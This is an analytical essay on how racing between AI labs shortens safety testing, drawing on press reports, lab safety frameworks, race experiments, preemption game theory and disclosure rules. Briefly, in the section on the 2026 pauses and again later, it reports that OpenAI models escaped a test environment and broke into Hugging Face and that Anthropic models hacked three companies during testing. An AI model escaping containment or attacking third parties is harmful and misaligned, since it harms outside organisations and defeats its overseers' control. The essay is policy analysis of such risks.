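OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that could also handle speech and images, in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch date suggests that OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have tested the model for longer if the conference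 had been later.

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that testers now had only days to test its models. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they would normally have had several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the change "reckless". Sources also said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Decoder later reported that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had longer, with three weeks to test o3 before its release.

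A second complaint was about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to training models further on specialized data and then testing how much they could help someone build a biological weapon. This takes custom datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini mentions a result of this kind for GPT-4o and none for newer models. Some testers also worked with unfinished versions of models, called checkpoints. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, that no standard required the extra training, and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

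OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for risks of severe harm, shows how automation changed safety testing. OpenAI published this version on April 15, a day before releasing o3. The policy divides tests into "scalable evaluations," which are automated and estimate whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and "deep dives," which include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and outside assessments. Every model the policy covers must go through the automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and can recommend a deep dive if it wants more evidence. OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

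A short testing period is partly a matter of design, because a computer can run in a day tests that once took people weeks. But an automated test finds only what its designers thought to look for. Running a million short conversations would probably not have revealed Sydney's hostility, which appeared mainly in long ones. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Automation also does little to explain why OpenAI would skip the specialized training, which nobody had automated. The narrower scope of the testing is therefore better evidence of haste than the number of days it took.

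Smaller updates could reasonably explain some of the rest. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1. To give every monthly release six months of testing, it would have to test about six versions at once, and each would be half a year old when it came out. But the pace of releases may itself be a result of competition, in which case small updates are one way a race shortens testing. Small changes also add up, and under the 2025 framework, a model OpenAI adapts from one it has already found below the danger threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a big jump in ability. The FAA used similar reasoning when it certified the 737 MAX as a modification of an aircraft it already knew.

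### OpenAI's "code red"

In December 2025, OpenAI was in the position Google had been in three years earlier. Google had released Gemini 3 in mid-November across products with billions of users, and the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users in October. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on December 1. ChatGPT was still far ahead, with 800 million weekly users.

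Under the memo, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Altman wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT instead, a person familiar with the memo told Bloomberg (*OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). A company in a race doesn't necessarily do everything faster. OpenAI gave up early advertising revenue to defend its main product, and the people it moved could in principle have included testers.

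A few days after the memo, 9to5Mac wrote that the emergency would reportedly bring the next upgrade forward, citing The Verge's sources for a planned release on December 9. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Executives said selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean a working version existed before the memo.

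Both accounts could be true. Altman's memo had already promised a new model for the following week, so the code red could not have started the project, but it could have cut days or a few weeks from the end. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions reports that some employees had asked for a later release so they could improve the model. If they did, they thought the date was too early, although the reported concern was the model's quality, not a particular danger.

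It is harder to say whether OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less. Early customers such as Shopify and Zoom were checking how well the model did their work, not looking for dangers, and the executives did not say in their quoted replies how long the safety testers had. Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said the model was safer than its predecessors on nearly every measure, including how it responds to users at risk of self-harm, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). But the model could score better on those measures even if OpenAI spent less time looking for problems that no existing test covers. The evidence here includes nothing like the recordings and internal documents that show how Google loosened its reviews after ChatGPT.

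Even during a declared emergency that month, OpenAI held back a feature that wasn't ready. It had promised to release an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in December, but postponed it to early 2026 because it was still working on how to recognize teenagers without misclassifying adults. OpenAI had less to lose by waiting, since adult mode was not competing with Gemini 3.

Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. OpenAI had reorganized its work around an overestimate of the threat.

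### How rivals entered the safety policies

Companies can also plan for competition in advance by writing it into their safety rules. The clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the case in which another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only on three conditions:

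- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It continues to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, and contrasted it with an earlier rule against releasing anything above "medium risk". That contrast slightly overstates the change, because the earlier rule applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards, and the new framework still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. However, a competitor's behavior can now lower the requirement.

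The reasoning is about marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds. If anyone can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan a cyberattack, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks. The argument is weak because it lets the most careless developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 9, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. The third condition would let OpenAI drop to 4. The first condition is supposed to prevent this when the drop would do real damage, but OpenAI itself judges the damage while it is losing customers to the rival.

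The public acknowledgment is the strongest of the three conditions, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made one. But a rival's release could also influence a safety decision without OpenAI invoking the clause, and so without a public acknowledgment. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's ordinary safeguards are good enough, one of the things it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments".

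Anthropic's policy changed more. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the CSET report's terms, this was "tying hands." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

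Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. By this account, Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected its rivals to be reckless, before it had to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

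An appendix replaces the old pledge with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
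| All competitors with such models can show strong protections | To match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for when several labs are level and at least one of them is careless. Preemption is most dangerous in that situation, and Anthropic has not promised to delay there. The first row closely resembles a result in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a leader who can see everyone's capability takes as many safety precautions as its lead allows and no more. The second row gives more reason for hope. If two labs both made the promise in that row and could check each other's protections, neither would need to fear losing the race by being cautious.

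The revision also added duties that don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it aims to have outside experts review these reports. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, even if the policy didn't require it. Any company is free to do that, but the 2023 pledge had given competitors a reason to expect a pause.

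### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic's revision, OpenAI did slow down on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes several measures:

- The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold while it ran smaller experiments.
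- Many other tasks involving Astra, its next major model, could not resume until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

In July, before the pause, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. The 2025 version of the framework calls for halting further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The pause was therefore partly in line with what OpenAI had said it would do, although in its statement OpenAI mainly cited the need for safeguards to stay ahead of the risks.

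OpenAI delayed the product only briefly, concluding on August 7 that Astra might have critical abilities and releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote a few days later that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That month OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

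Anthropic itself announced and explained its restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, which delayed access to the model but not its development. In the letter, Zarkesh also credits the company with delaying the training of its next frontier model, but that is a former employee's account, not the company's.

These pauses count against the strongest version of the race story, in which no lab can stop while its rivals continue, but they fit the weaker version well. In the worked example, a lab waits longer when it expects accidents to do it more harm, and doubling the initial accident cost adds 4.4 months of testing. The break-in at Hugging Face made that harm real, with a named victim and press coverage. OpenAI then slowed down for weeks rather than months, while competing as hard as before in other respects. A lab that slows down only after an accident has still skipped precautions that might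 have prevented it.

The incident also shows that testing time is a limited measure of safety, because OpenAI's models did the damage during a test. Six months of testing in an insecure environment could be more dangerous than one month in a secure one. OpenAI had deliberately left the models' safeguards off to measure their capabilities. Anthropic's models also lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models used inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

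### Races to publish a protein's structure

The labs' record doesn't show the effect of competition on its own, because other things also changed between 2022 and 2026. To isolate that effect, it helps to compare many similar projects, some with more rivals than others, using an objective measure of each one's quality. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found both the projects and the measure in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit.

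*Race to the Bottom* (2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit finished molecular structures. The archive records when a team collected its experimental data and when it deposited the result. The time between the two is roughly how long the team spent on analysis and checking, so it is reasonably comparable to the time an AI lab spends on testing. The archive also contains standard scores for how precise each structure is and how well it fits the data.

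Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential, meaning how much attention it was likely to attract, from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. Counting the rivals on each project would not have been enough, since teams may avoid proteins that others find difficult. They measured competition by whether other teams deposited structures of the same or very similar proteins at about the same time. Proteins with more potential attracted more competition, and teams finished their structures faster but at lower quality.

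Hill and Stein tested whether proteins with more potential had lower-quality structures because they were harder to solve. They looked at structural genomics groups, large consortia set up to solve many structures, whose scientists depended less on publishing first. The link between a protein's potential and poor quality was much weaker in these groups. If difficulty were the explanation, the link should have been about as strong there as elsewhere.

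The comparison doesn't fully settle why teams hurry, and the same ambiguity affects the AI case. A team might hurry just because the prize is bigger, with no rival in mind, like the single owner in the worked example. The example of consortium scientists doesn't completely rule this out, because they had less interest in credit of any kind. Still, researchers talk about being "scooped", or beaten to publication, often enough that fear of rivals is the more natural explanation.

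In a second study, *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein measured how being scooped affects a team. They looked at pairs of teams that had independently deposited the same structure before either deposit became public. Because both teams had finished, the loser hadn't given up or done much worse work. The scooped team's paper received about 20% fewer citations and was 18% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Most scooped teams still published, and the effect on careers was modest.

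If the winner gets 100 citations and the loser 80, they split the total about 56 to 44. That is a first-mover premium of 11%, little more than half the 20% in the worked example, yet teams still rushed. They may have rushed partly because they overestimated the premium. Structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected being scooped to hurt them considerably more than it did. Altman's fears about Gemini 3 and the early predictions that one chatbot would take the whole market were similar mistakes.

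### An experiment with paired players

Experimenters can set the rewards in a game, which nobody can do for biologists or AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a two-player game in which each player acts as a company developing a technology. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338.

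In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, it paid 2.4 units, compared with 1 for choosing Safe, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, it paid 2 units, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment group.

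For a race of nine rounds, the average length, these rules imply the following expected earnings for a player:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe, against a rival who is Unsafe once | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Even at the highest risk, a player who takes one shortcut does far better than if both players stay safe, provided the rival doesn't take one too. Two reckless players do very badly when the risk is 60% or 90%, but slightly better than two careful ones when it is 10%, so choosing Unsafe in the 10% group is hardly a mistake.

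Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their taste for gambling did not predict their choices. The researchers added a group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing the first results. The signs of the test statistics suggest that players in this group chose Unsafe more often than those in the other groups, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

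The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. This result barely reached statistical significance, and it fell short when the researchers left out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. In simpler regressions that average over these cases, being ahead made no clear difference. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weaker than the title suggests.

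The rules may also have produced some of the effect. A setback could only hit a player who won or tied, so someone too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the higher payments without risk. A real lab in third place can still cause an accident and suffer the consequences.

A rival's behavior was a better predictor. In the full analysis, players who had chosen Safe in the previous round had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it. Some pairs may have been more reckless from the start, however. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the figure fell to about 1.3 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the associations don't prove cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

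The experiment's biggest limitation here is that every participant had a rival. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so they can't say how people would have behaved alone or with a smaller prize for winning. Hill and Stein come closer to measuring the effect of racing itself.

### From biologists and players to AI companies

The best evidence that competition reduces care comes from teams of biologists working out protein structures, who least resemble an AI company. Such a team usually consists of a few people who must either keep checking or publish. An AI lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire more testers, buy more computing power and run tests in parallel, so it can finish sooner without testing less. It also has lawyers and customers who would punish a serious failure. But an AI lab can hide rushed testing more easily than biologists can hide a rushed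 structure, because other scientists can inspect and redo the structure, while outsiders can't repeat most of the lab's internal tests.

The winner's share of the prize also differs. In the experiment the winner took everything, while the biologists divided the credit fairly evenly. If the 63-to-37 split between ChatGPT and Gemini is any guide, AI companies are closer to the biologists, and the experiment exaggerates their temptation. But executives who believe that the first lab to build a much more powerful AI will win everything face incentives closer to those in the experiment.

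It is reasonable to think that competition explains part of the decline in OpenAI's testing time. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times gave it as the reason, GPT-4o's release date is consistent with that explanation, and Hill and Stein found the same pattern where they could check for other causes. How large a part it played is unknown, because automated tests, smaller updates and a much larger market would each have shortened the schedule too, and nobody outside the company has the figures needed to separate these effects.

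OpenAI must know when each model's testing began, how many hours experts spent on it and how often the Safety Advisory Group asked for a deep dive. If better tools were the whole explanation, these figures should have changed gradually as the tools improved. If competition mattered, testing should have been shorter, or deep dives rarer, for models released within a few weeks of a rival's launch than for similar models released in quieter months.

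## Disclosure before release

A lab with an unreleased model knows the model's capabilities, the dangers its testers have found, the planned release date and the demand it expects, while its rivals mostly have to guess. Sharing this information could slow a race by letting labs see that others are being careful, or speed it up by showing them how close they are to being beaten. Economists have modeled both effects.

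### Why openness can hasten a launch

In the standard model of preemption, the two firms know everything about each other. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, studied what changes when the firms can't see each other's progress. Two firms work on competing innovations, each of which gains value in random jumps, and ongoing research costs money. Either firm can end the race at any moment by patenting its innovation, and a firm always does better by patenting first than by being beaten. For an AI lab, the equivalent of patenting would be releasing a model.

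When progress is secret, a firm patents its innovation once it reaches a minimum value, and that minimum falls over time. Early in the race, the rival has probably achieved little, so the firm can wait for a better innovation. It settles for less as the rival has more chances to make progress.

When firms can see each other's progress, they lose patience almost immediately. Each firm sees the other getting close to patenting, so it becomes willing to patent something less valuable. The other firm then becomes more afraid of being beaten and lowers its own standard too. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's conditions, firms that can see each other's progress are as hasty from the start as secretive firms become only after a very long race. The public race has many equilibria, but even the most patient one ends sooner on average than the secret race. Secrecy therefore delays disclosure, and a leak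 can bring it forward.

Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that growing industrial espionage helps explain why companies have patented more since the mid-1980s. They also note that researchers at mechanical and chemical firms can often guess what competitors are working on. Those industries produce many patents that later patents rarely cite, while computing and communications produce fewer patents with more citations. Both patterns fit the theory but don't test it. Hopenhayn and Squintani offer espionage as one explanation alongside others, such as changes in patent law.

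A firm may not even know that it has a rival. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) studies competitors who enter at random, secret times and reveal themselves only when they move. It finds that this kind of secrecy also tends to reduce the losses from preemption. Anthropic was roughly such a hidden competitor when it held back the first Claude in 2022. If word of Claude did reach OpenAI and hurry ChatGPT, as some people suspect, that would be consistent with these models.

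In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, waiting makes an innovation more valuable but not safer, and nobody outside the two firms gets hurt. Their result favors secrecy about AI models only if labs would spend the extra time it gives them on testing.

### Why secrecy can make pacing harder

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether two firms can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

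If the firms can see each other's progress, the outcome depends on the level of danger, and they race when it is low. When the danger is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. At levels in between, racing and pacing (keeping to the safe limit) are both equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less speed by doing it.

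Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed release lag, L, during which each firm's new models stay hidden and produce neither profit nor danger. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise races forever. A firm that secretly speeds up benefits from the lag twice, because its rival notices nothing until the first faster model comes out, and the rival's own faster models then take another L to reach the market. By then the cheating firm has a permanent lead.

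To find out whether cheating pays, start the clock when the cheating firm's first faster model comes out. With a constant danger, the firm's expected profits from then on are

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r−α+βg+λ)s) ds + e^(β(1−g)L) · ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r−α+β+λ)s) ds

as a multiple of its current rate of profit. The symbols are:

- s is the time since the first faster model came out.
- α is the own-capability return, the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own technology advances.
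- β is the rival effect, the rate at which they shrink as the rival's technology advances.
- r is the discount rate, which measures the firm's impatience.
- g is the speed of safety research.
- λ is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once released models have outrun safety research.

The first integral covers the period when the rival's products still reflect its slower pace, and the second covers everything afterward. The factor e^(β(1−g)L) is the extra profit from the permanent lead. If both firms pace forever instead, each earns P(0) = 1/(r − g(α−β)). Cheating gets more attractive as L grows, so the longest tolerable lag is the L at which B(L) = P(0).

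Suppose α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. With a hazard of 0.8, the formula for cheating reduces to

B(L) = 1/2.3 − (1/2.3 − 1/2.8) · e^(−2.3L).

If the rival could respond immediately, cheating would be worth only 0.357. With a lag of one time unit it is worth 0.427, which is more than pacing. The two are equal when e^(−2.3L) is 0.448, which gives a lag of about 0.35. The same calculation for other hazards gives these limits:

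| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Greater danger allows more secrecy because a cheating firm benefits from its lead only until disaster strikes. A higher hazard shortens that period and makes cheating worth less, while the value of pacing stays at 0.4 because a pacing firm runs no risk. At a hazard of 1, cheating would be worth no more than pacing even if the rival never found out. At a hazard of 0.5 or less, cheating is worth more than pacing however short the lag.

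A real lab can't use these limits to work out how long it may hide a model. If a time unit were a year, 0.35 would be about four months. But the example would then also imply that each year of racing carries a 55% chance of disaster and that firms value next year's profits at a twentieth of today's. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

It is also doubtful that hidden models are harmless. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before the company released them. Secrecy can therefore hide an existing danger as well as make cheating easier.

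### When faster detection backfires

In their July 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that also doubt each other's rationality. Each firm is either rational or a type that never stops developing its technology, whatever the danger. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. A rational firm would want to stop immediately if it were sure that its rival would too.

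In one of their examples, the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09, or about an 8% chance. That counts as middling trust in the model because the danger is so great that a firm will stop on a small hope of being followed. What happens depends on how quickly news travels:

- At a detection rate below about 0.43 per time unit, both firms can stop together at the start. Neither wants to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, because disaster would probably come first.
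- Between about 0.43 and 1.79, proof arrives soon enough to be worth waiting for. Each firm waits for the other, so neither ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Above about 1.79, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will soon see that it has stopped and follow.

As detection gets faster, early stopping therefore becomes impossible and then possible again, though the firms now stop one after the other instead of together. If one time unit is a year, early stopping is impossible when the average detection delay is between about seven and about 28 months. A reporting scheme that made labs moderately more visible to each other could do harm if it shortened the delay to within a range like this.

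In this example, doubt about whether the other firm is rational matters much more than delay. If each firm knew the other was rational, racing forever would stop being an equilibrium once the average delay fell below 15 years.

### Which facts help and which facts hurry

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms make only one decision, when to end the race, so information about a rival can only change how much they fear losing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly and can respond if the other speeds up. Information about capability is therefore most likely to hurry labs that have no understanding with each other about restraint, and most useful to labs that do. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams also choose their safety only once, and risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability.

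Safety findings are more promising to disclose. In the earlier worked example, a lab that expects worse accidents tests for longer. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. But it is hard to describe a danger without revealing a capability. When Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview, it also told competitors what such a model could do. A lab can reduce this problem by sharing how it tested a model, or which safeguards failed, without publishing the model's best results.

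Publishing good safety results before release could speed up a race. A lab about to launch first has reason to wonder whether its rival is holding back because it found a problem. If the rival publishes clean test results, the lab loses that reason to wait. In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) studied firms that receive separate hints about whether the same risky project is worth investing in. They found that policies promoting disclosure by every firm may backfire, especially when competition is severe. When the firms are equally placed and the winner takes everything, competition eliminates all the profit, and how much the firms disclose doesn't affect overall welfare.

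Release dates are the most dangerous thing to announce, because a rival then knows exactly what date it has to beat. Google and OpenAI have each made announcements one day before a rival's scheduled event. If a company instead promises not to release before a certain date, rivals that believe it know how long they can safely keep testing, but a rival that wants to be first also learns how much time it has.

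Telling competitors about likely demand seems unlikely to make anyone safer. In the worked example, news of a larger market led labs to test for much less time. Labs also forecast demand poorly, as OpenAI did before ChatGPT, so rivals would probably react more to a published trial with real users than to a published forecast. A regulator, however, could use the information to ask for more testing of a product likely to reach hundreds of millions of people.

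Hopenhayn and Squintani describe one exception. They expected stronger patent rights to lead inventors to patent sooner, by letting them keep more of an innovation's value. But stronger rights also make future improvements more valuable, so firms wait longer when research is expensive compared with bringing a product to market. News of a bigger market could affect AI labs in the same way, since they spend so much on research, though serving a popular model is expensive too.

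### Early access for the US government

A government can learn about a model without telling the developer's rivals. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for this. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can ask for this decision during a model's development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may get the model later than these partners.

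A draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days. The blog post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said the change was probably good because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle, and a lab could have its next model ready before the government had finished with the last one.

The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, so the government should learn what a model can do without competitors finding out. Competitors could still find out if they are among the trusted partners, as some were for Mythos Preview.

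The order also says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. But on June 12, before agencies had put the framework in place, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice, the controls removed the models from public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

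Two weeks later, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them on June 26 only as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Altman tweeted that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

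Competitors therefore knew about the government's review of GPT-5.6. They also learned that OpenAI had a finished model, had wanted to release it to everyone that day, and was trying to reach general availability as fast as it could. In a preemption model, this kind of information makes a rival hurry. The delay may also have helped competitors by giving them about twelve days to respond before most people could use GPT-5.6. But a rival with a comparable model could expect the government to delay that model too, which would reduce the benefit of rushing.

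The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, argues that these steps are de facto licensing. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly that a president could secretly block one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS.

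The White House finalized the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. On October 30, the government told the group that all 30 records it had found were exempt from release, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

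*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the big developers have read the framework's rules, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework also doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does nothing to slow the release of advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

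There are good reasons to keep a model's hacking test results secret, but they don't apply to the review procedure, because publishing it would reveal little about the model's capabilities. If the procedure were public, labs could see that every competitor faced the same review, and each could wait with less fear of being beaten.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, directly addresses models that companies use internally. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must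 also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so rivals shouldn't see them. Rivals can see the general safety framework that each large developer must publish and the report it must release with a new model. California can therefore learn about a danger months before competitors do, but it receives the company's own summary, and the law gives it no right to test the model.

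The European Union's AI Act can give regulators even earlier notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, and it may know this before training is finished. Regulators learn from the notification that a very large model is coming, but little about how dangerous it is. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send regulators a detailed safety report, normally by the time they put the model on the market. Confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, though the Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

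Most duties under the EU AI Act apply only once a model reaches the European market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. It may therefore not cover a model that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 requires less detail in some respects, but it covers internal use more clearly.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal models became a bigger issue in 2026 because companies were using them for real work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before announcing it. In May, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite the assessment as an example of the gap between public and private capabilities, which they represent with a release lag.

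Supporters of more disclosure can argue that a rule about releases misses much of the danger, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Such a rule also lets labs appear careful without slowing down. A company could release nothing for a year while using ever stronger models to build their successors, and its rivals would see only the pause in releases. Rivals who suspected this would have little reason to slow down themselves.

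A serious objection is that detailed reports would tempt spies and could teach competitors how to catch up. If the reports leaked, they could set off the kind of unraveling that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe. Critics also worry that government involvement would mainly protect established companies, and the secret US framework makes this more plausible.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organization such as METR that follows research inside a company. This would shorten or remove the lag if rivals learned what the evaluator found. A report that only a government reads does not help a rival decide whether it can safely keep pacing.

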